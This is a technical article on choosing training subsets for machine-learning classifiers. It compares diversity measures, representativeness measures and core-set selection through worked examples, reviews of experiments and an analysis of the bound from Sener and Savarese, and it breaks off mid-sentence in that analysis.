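# Representativeness and diversity in choosing training data: why subsets without redundancy can train poor classifiers

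## What it means for a training subset to be diverse or representative

Training-subset selection means choosing a smaller set of examples from a large collection to train a machine-learning model on. In most research on the subject, the model is a classifier, a program that sorts inputs into classes, such as photographs into cats, ships and lorries. It learns from examples, each with a label that gives its correct class. The pool is the full set of available examples, and the budget is the number of them that may be labelled or kept for training.

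People train on a subset because labels and computing both cost money. *Learning From Less Data* (Kaushal, Doctor and colleagues, 2018) reports that ImageNet, the image collection behind much of the progress in computer vision, holds more than 15 million labelled images in over 22,000 categories. People had to label those images, and in fields such as medicine the only person able to do so may be a specialist with little time. ResNet, the network that won the ImageNet competition in 2015, took two to three weeks to train on a machine with eight graphics processors. Hardware has improved a great deal since then, but datasets have grown too, and *A Coreset Selection of Coreset Selection Literature* (Moser, Shanbhag and colleagues, 2025) also cites the energy use and carbon emissions of training.

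If the pool has no labels yet, the task goes by the name of active learning: a method picks examples, a person labels them, and often the cycle repeats. If the labels already exist, researchers speak of coreset selection or data pruning, and they report the pruning rate, the share of the pool that they discard. Moser and colleagues state the goal in the same form for both. Write P for the pool, S for the chosen subset and B for the budget. The ideal choice is

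S* = the subset S of P, with at most B examples, that minimises the expected error of a model trained on S

where the expectation runs over new examples from the same source as the pool. Nobody can find S* by trial. A pool of 50,000 images with a budget of 5,000 has more possible subsets than there are atoms in the observable universe, and each one would need its own training run. Practical methods therefore replace the expected error with something cheaper to calculate, and the dispute between diversity and representativeness is largely a dispute about what that replacement should be.

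Two examples are redundant when a model that has learned from one gains almost nothing from the other, as with neighbouring frames of a film. To avoid redundancy, a common rule is to choose examples that differ from one another. This keeps near-duplicates out of the subset, but the subset can still consist entirely of unusual examples, and a classifier trained only on those may do badly on the ordinary cases that make up most of the pool.

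### Four quantities

To define diversity and representativeness precisely, a method needs a measure of how similar two examples are. It compares their embeddings, the lists of numbers by which a model represents them. The model is usually a neural network already trained on other data. Each embedding is a point in a space with hundreds of dimensions, and the distance d(x, y) between two points measures how dissimilar the examples x and y are.

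The smallest distance between chosen examples is a measure of diversity:

m(S) = the minimum of d(s, t) over all pairs of different examples s and t in S

A large m(S) means that no two chosen examples are close. Kaushal and colleagues call this function Disparity-Min, and a method that maximises it spreads its choices as far apart as it can. The function depends only on the examples in S, so replacing every unchosen example in the pool would not change m(S). Kaushal and colleagues therefore separate diversity from representativeness, which also depends on how similar the chosen examples are to the rest of the pool.

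The covering radius takes the rest of the pool into account:

R(S) = the maximum, over every x in P, of the distance from x to its nearest example in S

The covering radius R(S) of a chosen subset S is the largest distance from any pool example to its nearest chosen example. When R(S) is small, every pool example is close to a chosen one. Finding the subset with the smallest radius is computationally hard, so in practice methods approximate it by adding one example at a time. The covering radius is appealing partly because a mathematical bound connects it to the model's error.

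Mean distance uses the same list of numbers but averages them:

D(S) = (1/N) × the sum, over every x in P, of the distance from x to its nearest example in S

A single remote example can determine the covering radius, but it has a weight of only 1/N in the mean distance D(S), where N is the size of the pool. Kaushal and colleagues use a closely related measure, the Facility-Location function, which adds up the similarity of each pool example to its nearest chosen one. If similarity is a constant minus distance, the subset that maximises Facility-Location also minimises D(S). The name comes from the problem of placing warehouses so that customers are, on average, close to one. Facility-Location has diminishing returns, meaning that an extra example adds no more to a large subset than to a smaller one inside it. Because of this, a method that adds the best remaining example at each step reaches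 at least about 63% of the best possible score. The number of comparisons grows with the square of the pool size, so shortcuts are needed for pools of millions.

Typicality describes a single example. In the definition of Hacohen, Dekel and Weinshall (2022), in *Active Learning on a Budget*, an example is typical if it lies in a dense region of the input space, whatever its label. A simple way to put a number on density is

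T(x) = 1 / (the average distance from x to its K nearest neighbours in the pool)

for some fixed K, such as 20. Since T(x) belongs to one example at a time, it contains no information about whether two typical examples are typical of the same thing.

Qiu, Leong and LaTourrette (2026) illustrate the differences with mammals in *What Makes a Good Example?*, a study of how people pick examples for teaching. Someone who wants typical mammals picks dogs and cats, while someone who wants diversity picks bats and whales, which are at opposite extremes of the category. Someone who wants a pair that jointly represents the category, with every mammal reasonably similar to one of the two, might pick otters and elephants. Their joint criterion is again Facility-Location. They measure typicality as an example's average similarity to the whole category, which can differ from local density, because an example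 halfway between two dense groups may have a high average similarity to the category although nothing lies near it.

Qiu and colleagues then asked 24 adults to teach a newcomer about an invented species by choosing one, two or three of its members as examples. The members varied along a single dimension between two extreme forms. When choosing one example, people most often picked the midpoint, in 26.4% of trials. When choosing two, they most often picked the two extremes, and when choosing three, they most often picked the extremes and the middle. Across all conditions, joint representativeness, alone or combined with diversity, predicted the choices better than typicality or diversity did. The study shows that a sensible choice can change with the number of examples allowed, but the sample was small and the learners were imaginary, so it is not evidence about which examples teach best.

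### Three senses of "representative"

Statisticians were already arguing about the word "representative" when William Kruskal and Frederick Mosteller published a four-part survey of its uses in 1979 and 1980. Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard (2022) review that survey in *Data Representativity for Machine Learning and AI Systems* and count six meanings, one of which is unsupported praise for a dataset. Three of the six can describe a training subset.

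A sample can be representative in three senses. It may be a miniature of the population, with each group keeping the same share. If 90% of the pool is photographs of dogs, so is 90% of the subset. It may consist of typical cases, each similar to the average member of its group. Or it may provide coverage, which Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard compare to Noah's Ark, by including something from every region of the population without having to match the proportions.

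Researchers have used all three as working methods, as Bethlehem (2009) recounts in *The rise of survey sampling*. In the later nineteenth century, researchers who could not question everybody wrote monograph studies. Following the Belgian statistician Adolphe Quetelet's idea of the average man, they collected information on typical people and avoided extreme ones. In 1895 Anders Kiaer, the head of Norway's statistical office, proposed surveying a miniature of the country instead. His new idea was that a sample should reproduce the population's variation in the right proportions. Kiaer's survey collected 120,000 completed forms. He used census data to give each type of district its proper weight and told interviewers to visit rich and poor houses as well as middling ones. He also spread the chosen streets across each city, so his plan included coverage as well.

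The senses pull against each other as soon as the budget is small. Suppose that a pool has two groups, with 90% of the examples in one and 10% in the other. One of the coverage measures that Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard list is entropy,

C(S) = −(s₁ log s₁ + s₂ log s₂)

where s₁ and s₂ are the shares of the two groups in the subset. An even split scores 0.69, the maximum. A perfect miniature, at 90 to 10, scores 0.33. A subset can therefore be an excellent miniature and poor by the standard of coverage, and an even split that is ideal for coverage gives a distorted picture of the pool. Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard looked at how 108 papers introducing new datasets at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference in 2021 used the idea. Coverage appeared in 61% of them, the miniature in 14% and typical cases in 13%, with some papers using several senses at once.

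The four quantities match these senses, though not perfectly. The covering radius is a strict form of coverage, and T(x) expresses the typical-case sense. Mean distance, D(S), comes closest to the miniature. It is related to the earth mover's distance, a standard way to compare two distributions, which treats them as piles of soil and measures the least work needed to turn one into the other. If each chosen example is weighted by the share of the pool that lies nearest to it, the least work comes from moving each pool example to its nearest chosen one, and the average distance moved is D(S). If training instead counts every chosen example equally, a subset may have a low mean distance and still contain the groups in the wrong proportions. In the debate over training data, a representative subset is roughly a miniature of the pool, with most of its examples where most of the pool lies.

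All of this assumes that distance in the embedding tracks what matters for the task. Chasalow and Levy (2021), in *Representativeness in Statistics, Politics, and Machine Learning*, repeat a textbook example from survey research, in which a researcher estimates the average length of people's right arms by measuring their left arms and choosing people whose left arms are close to the average. This works because the two lengths are closely related, and early survey researchers who relied on weaker relations ran into trouble. In subset selection, the embedding corresponds to the left arm, which can be measured, and the unknown labels correspond to the right arm.

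Zhou, Hua and colleagues (2026) argue in *Rethinking Representativeness and Diversity in Dynamic Data Selection* that a subset can contain images near the centre of every cluster and still miss common attributes, such as overall colour, that do not correspond to those centres. They propose breaking each embedding into many features and calling an image representative if it has many of the features that occur most often across the dataset. Their method selects a new subset on each pass through the data, and they define diversity over the whole training run, as the inclusion of rarer features over time. The definitions are still in dispute, so two papers that both report a "representative" subset may have measured different things.

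### Why a random subset is hard to beat

Selection methods are usually tested against a random baseline, a subset of the same size drawn at random. Drawing B examples at random from a pool of N gives each example a B/N chance of selection, so a region that holds a share q of the pool receives qB of the choices on average. With a budget of 100, a region holding half the pool gets about 50 examples, give or take 5. The subset therefore roughly matches the pool's proportions, and drawing it requires neither an embedding nor a decision about which features of the data matter. The US National Academies write that a simple random sample "gives an unbiased representation of the population".

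Zhou and colleagues show what this means for training. Training adjusts a model step by step, and the direction of each step, the gradient, is an average over examples of the adjustment that each one calls for. Write gᵢ for the adjustment from example i. Training on the full pool uses

full gradient = the sum over i of (1/N) gᵢ

If a selection method includes example i with frequency πᵢ, then the average gradient from subsets of size B is

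expected subset gradient = the sum over i of (πᵢ/B) gᵢ

and the bias is the difference between them, the sum over i of (πᵢ/B − 1/N) gᵢ. When every πᵢ equals B/N, each bracket is zero and the bias disappears. A method that favours some examples makes their brackets positive and the others negative, so on average it pulls the model away from where the full data would take it. Zhou and colleagues derive this for methods that reselect during training, but the same algebra holds for a single draw, with πᵢ as the probability of selection.

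Bias can help when it favors examples that the model learns more from, and every successful alternative to random selection does something like this. The algebra shows only that the bias also does some harm, which the benefit must outweigh.

A random sample is representative only on average, and any single draw can be lopsided. Chasalow and Levy quote a statistician who observed in 1939 that the long run is little comfort to "the victim of a poor draw". Jerzy Neyman, whose 1934 paper did much to establish random sampling, dealt with this by calling the sampling method representative, rather than the sample. The problem is worst for small regions of the pool. A region that holds 1% of a large pool gets one example on average in a random sample of 100, but it gets none in about 37% of draws.

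Random selection is a strong baseline in experiments, within limits. Moser and colleagues note that it needs no computation beyond the draw and can compete with elaborate methods on large, varied datasets, because redundancy in the pool lets a random subset cover much of what the pool contains. They add that it tends to fall behind once the pruning rate passes about 90%. Hacohen and colleagues cite several studies in which random selection beat most active-learning strategies for neural networks when few or no labels were available at the start. At small budgets, then, it is possible to do better than random selection, but many proposed strategies do worse.

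Zhou and colleagues compared methods on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, using 30% of the images at a time. Drawing a new random 30% for each pass gave 93.0% accuracy. Three methods that calculate a subset once and keep it, MoSo, DP and MoDS, reached 91.1%, 90.8% and 90.6%, though a fourth, D², reached 93.3%. The comparison favors the random draw, because a model given a new subset on each pass eventually trains on most of the images.

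A random subset also keeps the biases of the collection it is drawn from. It contains more molecules from the collection's dense regions, which hold the compounds that chemists find easiest to make, and a model meant for the whole range of chemistry would be biased towards them too. *MolPILE* (2025), which presents a collection of 222 million molecules, therefore recommends diverse subsets over random ones. The paper shows that the molecules in its diverse subsets lie further apart, but the selection procedure maximises that distance, so the result does not establish whether a model would learn more from them.

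### A pool of 100 points

A small example shows how the quantities can disagree. The embedding is one-dimensional, so every example is a point on a line. Class A has 49 points at 0 and one at −20. Class B has 49 points at 4 and one at 10. A nearest-neighbour classifier gives each point the label of the nearest chosen point, and accuracy is the share of the 100 points that it labels correctly. The selection rules cannot use the labels. The example is artificial, with outliers placed to cause problems, and real embeddings are far messier.

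With a budget of two, four pairs are worth comparing.

| Chosen points | Smallest distance | Covering radius | Mean distance | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −20 and 10 | 30 | 10 | 7.84 | 51% |
| −20 and 4 | 24 | 6 | 2.02 | 51% |
| 0 and 4 | 4 | 20 | 0.26 | 100% |
| 0 and 0 | 0 | 20 | 2.26 | 50% |

The two points farthest apart are −20 and 10. The boundary falls halfway between them, at −5, so the classifier mislabels the 49 class A points at 0. It correctly labels the 50 class B points and the single point at −20, for an accuracy of 51%.

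Choosing the pair that minimizes the covering radius does not improve the result. No pair has a smaller radius than (−20, 4), whose radius is 6, the distance from 4 to the point at 10. But the boundary is now at −8, so the 49 points at 0 are again on the wrong side. One of the two selected points is an outlier, because leaving it out would have raised the radius to at least 20.

The pair (0, 4) classifies every point correctly, even though its covering radius of 20 is poor. Its mean distance is only 0.26, because 98 of the 100 points coincide with a chosen point and the other two are 20 and 6 away. For (−20, 4), 49 points are 4 away from the nearest chosen point and one is 6 away, so the mean is 2.02. With (0, 4), the outlier at −20 still gets the right label because it is closer to 0 than to 4. A large distance to the nearest chosen point causes an error only when that point belongs to the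 other class, and the covering radius does not take class into account.

Selecting by typicality alone can also fail. With K = 20, every point at 0 or 4 has at least 20 neighbours in the same place, so its average distance to them is zero and its typicality is the highest possible. The point at −20 scores 1/20 and the point at 10 scores 1/6. A rule that picks the two most typical points could therefore pick both from 0, and the classifier would label everything A and get 50%. Both points are typical, but they are redundant, which is what diversity is meant to prevent.

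Random selection does better on average than three of the four pairs. Of the 4,950 possible pairs, 2,401 have one point at 0 and one at 4 and give 100% accuracy. Another 2,450 take both points from the same class and give 50%, and the remaining 99 give 51%. The average is 74.3%, well above the 51% that comes from maximising the smallest distance or minimising the covering radius, but any single draw has a roughly even chance of giving 100% or about 50%.

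Minimizing mean distance is no guarantee either, because it can leave out a small class entirely. If class B has only four points, three at 4 and one at 10, and class A stays the same, the pair with the lowest mean distance is (−20, 0). Its distances total 22, against 26 for (0, 4). Both chosen points are in class A, so the classifier gets every member of class B wrong and still scores 50 out of 54, or 93%.

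In the original pool, the spread-out rule still gives 51% accuracy with a third choice, because it picks −20, 0 and 10, which leaves the points at 4 closer to 0 than to 10. Both that set and (−20, 4, 10) minimise the covering radius, and both give 51%. Minimising mean distance selects (−20, 0, 4), which gives 100%.

When four points are chosen, the rule that maximises the smallest distance between them must take one from each of the four positions, since any other selection would include two points in the same place. Accuracy is then 100%, and the covering radius and the mean distance both fall to zero. Four points chosen at random give an average accuracy of 93.6%, because about 12 draws in 100 take every point from the same class.

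## Spread-out against central images: a direct comparison on six datasets

Kaushal and colleagues selected training images using Disparity-Min for diversity and Facility-Location for representativeness, then trained the same kind of classifier on each selection. They published the comparison in 2018 and again, with more datasets, in 2019. In the 2019 version, Disparity-Min gave the better classifier on two datasets and Facility-Location on the other four.

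### How the two functions choose

Written as a formula, the Facility-Location score of a subset S of the pool P is

f(S) = the sum, over every x in P, of the largest similarity between x and any example in S

Finding the subset with the highest score is too expensive, so a greedy algorithm builds one step by step:

1. Start with an empty subset.
2. For each example not yet chosen, calculate its gain, which is how much f(S) would rise if that example joined the subset.
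3. Add the example with the largest gain.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the budget runs out.

The pool of 100 points from the previous section, with its outliers at −20 and 10, illustrates this. Similarity here is 30 minus distance, since 30 is the largest distance in the pool. At the first step, the points at 0 and 4 tie with a gain of 2,774. If the algorithm takes a point at 0, a point at 4 would then add 200, the outlier at −20 would add 20 and the outlier at 10 would add 10, so it takes a point at 4 next. It takes the outliers third and fourth.

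The diminishing returns of Facility-Location mean that, if A is a subset of B and x is in neither,

f(A with x) − f(A) ≥ f(B with x) − f(B)

In the example, adding the point at 10 would raise the score by 2,186 if the subset were empty, by 10 if it contained 0, and by only 6 if it contained both 0 and 4. Kaushal and colleagues report that in practice the greedy subset often reaches 98% of the best possible score, above the guaranteed 63%.

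Diminishing returns also make the algorithm faster. An example's gain can only shrink as the subset grows, so its gain from an earlier step is an upper limit on its current one. A "lazy" version sorts the examples by their old gains and recalculates the top example's gain first. If the new gain is still higher than all the other old gains, the algorithm adds that example without recalculating the rest.

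The greedy algorithm for Disparity-Min starts from any example and then keeps adding the one farthest from its nearest chosen example. Starting from 0 in the same pool, it picks −20, then 10, then 4. Starting from 4, it picks −20, then 10, then 0. Either way, it takes both outliers before it reaches the second dense group. Disparity-Min does not have diminishing returns, but the smallest distance between examples in the greedy subset is still at least half the best possible.

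*Streaming algorithms for robust max-min diversification* (2026) describes this objective as "particularly vulnerable" to noisy points and proposes ignoring a fixed number of points, those farthest from their nearest neighbours. In the example, ignoring two points removes −20 and 10. The two remaining points that are farthest apart are 0 and 4, which classify the whole pool correctly.

### The experiment

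The main experiment of Kaushal and colleagues used active learning in rounds. Each round began by training a classifier on the images labelled so far and measuring its accuracy on images held out for testing. The classifier then gave every unlabelled image a probability for each class, from which the researchers calculated its uncertainty. The simplest of their three formulas is

uncertainty = 1 − the highest class probability

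An image that the classifier rates 51% cat and 49% dog has an uncertainty of 0.49. The researchers kept the most uncertain 10% of images and used either Disparity-Min or Facility-Location to choose a batch from them, usually about 1% of the data. People labelled the batch, and the next round began. On Cats vs Dogs, each batch had about 167 images chosen from roughly 1,670 candidates.

Because of this filter, Facility-Location chose images that represented the uncertain candidates, which may differ a good deal from the whole pool. The experiment therefore compares two ways of avoiding repetition among uncertain images, and is only indirect evidence about choosing from a whole pool.

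The researchers trained the classifiers in two ways. For fine-tuning, they took a network already trained on other images and continued training it on the new ones. For what they call transfer learning, they kept the network fixed and trained logistic regression, a much simpler classifier, on its embeddings.

| Dataset | Task | Classes | Training images | Training method | Better function |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
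| Adience | Gender of a face | 2 | 1,614 | Fine-tuning | Disparity-Min |
| Cats vs Dogs | Animal | 2 | 16,668 | Fine-tuning | Disparity-Min |
| FaceData | Identity of a face | 255 | 2,345 | Transfer learning | Facility-Location |
| MIT-67 | Indoor scene | 67 | 10,438 | Transfer learning | Facility-Location |
| Caltech-101 | Object | 101 | 7,900 | Transfer learning | Facility-Location |
| ImageNet | Object | 1,000 | 1.2 million | Transfer learning | Facility-Location |

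On all six datasets, adding either function to uncertainty sampling beat uncertainty sampling alone, which usually beat random selection. The advantage shrank as fewer unlabelled images remained. The researchers show these results only as graphs, so the gap between the two functions is hard to judge.

They do give figures for a different use of the subsets, choosing training settings. They took 5% of ImageNet with each method, used it to choose among five settings, and then trained a network on all of ImageNet with the chosen setting. The setting chosen with the Facility-Location subset gave close to 59.5% top-5 accuracy (the share of images whose correct class was among the network's five best guesses), compared with about 52.5% for Disparity-Min and 42% for a random subset. Each figure depends on one choice among five settings, so another random subset might have led to a much better result.

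### Does redundancy explain the split?

Kaushal and colleagues attribute the split in results to redundancy and the number of classes. Adience and Cats vs Dogs have two classes and many similar pictures, including several photographs of the same person in Adience. A method that spreads out its choices avoids selecting near-duplicates in these datasets. The other four datasets have many classes and little repetition, and the researchers found that Disparity-Min tended to pick outliers.

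The results on these six datasets don't show whether the split comes from the number of classes or the number of similar pictures, because the two datasets with only two classes are also the ones with many similar pictures. The researchers also used fine-tuning only on those two, so the training method could explain the split equally well.

The 2018 version helps to separate the effect of redundancy from that of the number of classes. It includes GenderData, a set of 2,200 faces with the same task and two classes as Adience but without repeated faces. Facility-Location did much better than Disparity-Min on this set. If the number of classes were decisive, Disparity-Min should have won there too. The 2018 version wrongly describes GenderData as having more classes than Adience, although its own table lists two for each, and so leaves out some of the best evidence that redundancy matters.

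That version also weakens the case that the training method is the cause. On Adience, Disparity-Min still matched or beat Facility-Location when the researchers switched to logistic regression. On a 30-class part of Caltech-101, Facility-Location matched or beat Disparity-Min even with fine-tuning. But these gaps were smaller, so the training method may still matter.

The 2018 conclusion contradicts the results section on when Disparity-Min has a problem with picking outliers. According to the conclusion, this happens when images within a class are similar, but according to the results section, it happens when they are varied. In 2019 the researchers kept only the view that Disparity-Min works best on redundant data.

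Their video experiment fits that view. They recorded about 20 surveillance videos at one frame per second, producing 76,300 images, many nearly identical. They chose frames to train an object detector, without using labels or an uncertainty filter. Disparity-Min did best, with Facility-Location close behind, and both beat random selection by almost 5% on the standard accuracy score for detection.

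*A Lagrangian Duality Approach to Active Learning* (2022) reports a more controlled test, which added copies of every image to STL-10, a standard image dataset. The duplicates badly hurt selection by uncertainty alone, because copies of the same uncertain image entered the batch together. A method that took one image from each cluster of similar images did better, but lost that advantage when allowed to take more from each. This shows that some form of diversity is valuable when the data contains duplicates. The test did not compare Disparity-Min with Facility-Location, so it does not show that Disparity-Min is better.

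Facility-Location also avoids duplicates, because a second copy of a chosen image adds almost nothing to the score. Its weaker results on redundant data may arise because it still counts every copy in the pool. If one person appears in 20 photographs and another in two, the first person's photographs carry ten times the weight, even though the extra ones may add little information about how to tell men from women. Disparity-Min ignores these counts. Kaushal and colleagues did not test this or measure how much redundancy each dataset contained, so their explanation is plausible but rests on a few comparisons.

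In another experiment, they chose between 5% and 100% of FaceData and GenderData and labelled each test image according to its five nearest neighbours in the subset. Facility-Location did much better than Disparity-Min or random selection, and about 40% of the data gave similar accuracy to the full set. Facility-Location ought to do well in this setting, because earlier theory had derived it from the nearest-neighbour classifier.

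### Combining the two with uncertainty

Instead of choosing one function for each dataset, it is possible to put both aims into a single score. Kabkab, Alavi and Chellappa (2016), in *DCNNs on a Diet*, did this for images that already had labels. They first divided each round's budget among the classes, giving more to those on which the classifier was doing badly. Within each class they looked for the subset with the highest value of

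λ₁ × (average distance between chosen images) − λ₂ × (average distance between chosen and unchosen images) + λ₃ × (average uncertainty of chosen images)

The three parts measure diversity, representativeness and uncertainty, and the weights λ₁, λ₂ and λ₃ set their relative importance. Because the labels were known, the uncertainty term also favoured images that the classifier confidently misclassified. The representativeness term averages over all the chosen images, whereas Facility-Location uses only the nearest one. It therefore favours images near the middle of a class, and the diversity term is needed to keep the chosen images from clustering together.

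The researchers changed the weights during training. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, they started with λ₂ at ten times λ₁ and λ₃ at zero, so that the first images would be typical. They then lowered λ₂ and raised λ₃ to bring in harder images. Their method reached 94% accuracy with fewer than 350 images, while random selection needed about 700.

With 20% of the labels wrong, the method beat random selection by more than 5 percentage points. The paper reports that only 6.5% of the images the method chose had wrong labels, but it also gives a count of 93 such images after 12 rounds, which would be about 15% if each round added 50 images. Either share is below the 20% expected from random selection. With four of the ten classes cut to between 10 and 20 images each, the method reached 90.14% accuracy with 450 images, while random sampling from the whole training set reached 86.91%.

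The last test used photographs of 20 people and a network already trained on other faces.

| Images chosen | Three-term method | Random selection |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 89.69% | 80.05% |
| 500 | 93.23% | 90.79% |
| 1,300 | 97.00% | 94.89% |
| 1,600 | 97.15% | 94.89% |

The method's lead over random selection was largest at 100 images, when the uncertainty weight was still zero and the chosen photographs were clear, frontal and typical of each person. Later rounds added blurred faces, extreme poses and an unusually young picture of one person. Representativeness may explain part of the early gain, but the method also divided the budget among classes differently from a random draw. Kabkab and colleagues compared the method only with random selection and did not remove the terms one at a time, so the contribution of each is unknown.

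### What later work confirms

These results come from old models. Kaushal and colleagues used networks from around 2014 and 2015, and for four of their six datasets they trained only a logistic regression classifier. Kabkab and colleagues used LeNet, a 1990s design, for the digits. Later studies used somewhat newer networks, mostly ResNet-18, which is small by current standards.

Moser, Nauen and colleagues (2025), in *SubZeroCore*, compared ResNet-18 classifiers trained on subsets of the 1,000-class ImageNet dataset chosen by Facility-Location and by k-center greedy. K-center greedy is meant to reduce the covering radius, but it adds examples by the same farthest-point rule as greedy Disparity-Min. With 90% of the training images removed, Facility-Location reached 52.49% accuracy and k-center greedy 48.11%. With 80% removed, the accuracies were 60.06% and 59.06%. On CIFAR-10 with 80% removed,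 k-center greedy was slightly ahead, with 87.3% against 86.6%, but the difference was smaller than the variation between runs of Facility-Location.

Bilmes, Bhatt and Das (2026) further support the 2019 ImageNet result in *How Much Is a Dataset Worth?*. They built many ImageNet subsets of equal size, trained ResNet-18 for the same number of steps on each, and checked which score best predicted accuracy. Facility-Location predicted it well. The Vendi score, a popular measure of diversity, predicted it poorly because accuracy rose with the score up to a point, then fell. Earlier researchers had found a good correlation between the Vendi score and accuracy, but they had not tried the subsets with the highest scores. The study did not include Disparity-Min, and some of its subsets were deliberately bad, which makes it easier for a score to predict accuracy.

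The better kind of subset also depends on how much data is kept. In *MILO*, Killamsetty, Evfimievski and colleagues (2023) trained ResNet-18 on fixed subsets of CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. Representative subsets gave better accuracy at 10% of the data, and diverse subsets, including those from Disparity-Min, did better at 30%. They also scored how difficult the chosen images were for a model. At 1% of the data, the average difficulty was 0.95 for Disparity-Min and 0.50 for Facility-Location. At 30% it was 0.79 and 0.68, so the two selections had become more alike in difficulty.

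This does not match Adience and Cats vs Dogs, where the advantage of Disparity-Min was greatest with few labelled images. The difference could come from the redundancy of those datasets, the uncertainty filter, or the use of networks already trained on other images. Killamsetty and colleagues also found that diversity worked better when they drew a new subset on each pass through the data. Their final method uses representative subsets for the first sixth of training, then random subsets weighted towards the images that Disparity-Min ranks highly.

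## Core-set selection: covering the most distant images

The farthest-point rule that Kaushal and colleagues used to pick diverse images is also the usual way to make the covering radius small. In *Active Learning for Convolutional Neural Networks*, Sener and Savarese (2017) built an active-learning method on this rule and supported it with a bound on the model's loss, the measure of error that training tries to reduce. The method, called core-set selection or greedy k-center, became a standard comparison in active learning, but several later studies found that it did not reliably beat random selection. The bound's guarantee and the conditions it requires help explain why.

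### How the method chooses

Core-set selection starts from some labelled images, which Sener and Savarese drew at random, and adds a batch in each round:

1. Train a network on the images labelled so far.
2. Use the network's final fully connected layer to give every image in the pool an embedding.
3. For each unlabelled image, calculate the distance to its nearest labelled image.
4. Put the image with the largest such distance in the batch, and update the other distances as if it already had a label.
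5. Repeat step 4 until the batch is full. People then label the batch, and the next round trains a new network from scratch.

This greedy rule may not find the batch with the smallest possible covering radius, but its radius is at most twice the smallest. Suppose that after B additions the farthest image is at distance r from its nearest chosen image. That image and the B added ones must all be at least r apart, because each addition was the farthest image available at its turn. Any other batch of B images must also cover these B + 1 images. Either two of them share the same nearest image in the new batch, which must be at least r/2 from one of them, or one of them is closest to an image in the starting set, at least r away. No batch can therefore have a radius below r/2.

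Sener and Savarese also used an integer-programming solver to get closer to the smallest radius. With 10,000 labelled images and 5,000 to add, the greedy rule took 2 seconds once the distances had been computed, while the full procedure took about six minutes. The solver gave slightly better accuracy than the greedy rule on CIFAR-100.

They tested the method on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, using the VGG-16 network and five random starting sets. It beat every alternative they tried, including random selection and several kinds of uncertainty sampling. They reported that k-medians, an alternative that labels the centres of clusters, worked poorly. They argued that a random starting set already covers these centres, so k-medians adds little by labelling more images there, and it labels none in the tails of the distribution.

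### The bound and its proof

Sener and Savarese split a model's expected loss on new examples into three parts: how much the loss on new examples differs from the loss on the pool, the loss on the labelled examples, and the gap between the average loss on the pool and on the labelled examples. Large networks usually keep the first two small, so the method aims at the gap. The bound is

gap ≤ R(S) × (λ_ℓ + λ_η L C) + √(L² log(1/γ) / 2N)

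with probability at least 1 − γ. R(S) and N are the covering radius and the pool size, as before, C is the number of classes and L is the largest possible loss. The two λ constants limit how fast things can change with distance. Moving an example by a distance d changes the model's loss by at most λ_ℓ d, and changes the probability of any class by at most λ_η d. The theorem also assumes that the pool is a set of independent random draws and that the trained model has zero loss on every chosen example.

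Write η_c(x) for the probability that an example at x belongs to class c, and ℓ(x, c) for the model's loss at x if the correct class is c. The proof then has five steps:

1. Take any pool example x and a chosen example s within R(S) of it. The expected loss at x is the sum over all classes c of η_c(x) ℓ(x, c).
2. Replace η_c(x) with η_c(s). Each of the C probabilities changes by at most λ_η R(S) and multiplies a loss of at most L, so this adds at most λ_η L C R(S).
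3. Replace ℓ(x, c) with ℓ(s, c). This adds at most λ_ℓ R(S), because the probabilities sum to 1.
4. What remains is the expected loss at s, which is zero by assumption.
5. Average over the pool. The actual labels vary randomly around these expectations, and a standard result called Hoeffding's inequality limits the effect to the square-root term.

The square-root term is tiny for a large pool (about 0.005 with N = 50,000, L = 1 and γ = 0.05), so the bound depends almost entirely on the radius. The number of labels does not appear in the formula, and Sener and Savarese point out that a new label improves the bound only if it reduces the radius. A thousand extra labels in the densest part of the pool could leave the bound unchanged.

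The theory does not quite fit the networks in the experiments. The researchers proved that the loss changes gradually when it is the distance between the predicted and correct class probabilities, but they trained with cross-entropy. The constant λ_ℓ also contains a factor α, the largest total weight feeding into a neuron, raised to the power of the number of layers, which gives 65,536 for α = 2 and the 16 layers of VGG-16. The researchers note that α can be made arbitrarily small without changing any predicted label, but shrinking the weights also pushes the predicted probabilities towards equality, so the loss on the labelled examples would no longer be zero.

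### Why one isolated image attracts a label

The outliers in the 100-point example showed that a single point can determine the covering radius. If a pool image's nearest neighbour is at distance h, the radius can fall below h only if that image is labelled.

Suppose a pool contains 50,000 images, of which 49,990 lie within distance 1 of one of ten centres. The other ten are strays, each at least 5 away from every other image. With a budget of 20, choosing the ten centres and the ten strays gives a radius of 1. Any subset with a radius below 5 must include all ten strays, so half the labels go to 0.02% of the pool. The strays might be corrupted files or rare but genuine cases, and the radius is the same either way.

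Sener and Savarese knew about this weakness and let their solver leave up to one in 10,000 images in the unlabelled pool uncovered. In this example that is about five images, so the solver would still have to label the other five strays to bring the radius below 5.

*Active Learning Through a Covering Lens* (Yehuda, Dekel and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the problem with 600 points in a plane. With a budget of five points, core-set selection picks only outliers.

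### An average replaced by a maximum

The proof compares each pool example with a chosen example near it, so it could use the actual distance between the two. Equilbey (2026), in *Does coverage explain core-set active learning?*, points out that the covering radius comes in only when the proof replaces each of those distances with the largest one. Leaving out that replacement gives

pool loss ≤ weighted loss on S + (λ_ℓ + λ_η L) × D(S) + the same square-root term

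where D(S) is the mean distance. The weights count each chosen example in proportion to the number of pool examples nearest to it. This version does not need the loss on the chosen examples to be zero.

The bound also no longer depends on the number of classes C when the labels of the chosen examples are certain. The original proof allows the probability of every class to change and adds up the possible losses. If the chosen example is certainly a cat, an image at distance d from it fails to be a cat with probability at most λ_η d, and only then can the difference in class increase the loss, by at most L. The difference therefore adds at most λ_η L d to the expected loss, however many classes there are. Sener and Savarese attributed the method's smaller advantage on CIFAR-100 to the bound's growth with the number of classes, but that growth comes from a loose step in the proof, which weakens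 their explanation.

Equilbey also found that zero training loss is not enough for step 4. Suppose every image is equally likely to belong to either of two classes, and only one image is labeled. A model that predicts that label everywhere has zero training loss, and both its loss for a given class and the class probabilities are the same for every image. The bound therefore shrinks to its small square-root term, yet the model is wrong on about half the pool. The proof excludes this case by assuming zero loss for every class that a chosen example could have had. For common measures of loss, that can be true only if each chosen example's class is certain.

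### When the bound is informative

A bound on the loss is useful only if it is below L, the largest loss possible. To see when that happens, Equilbey uses Δ, the smallest distance between two pool examples of different classes. If every label is certain, the probability of a class has to go from 1 to 0 over the distance Δ, so λ_η is at least 1/Δ. The first term of the original bound is then at least

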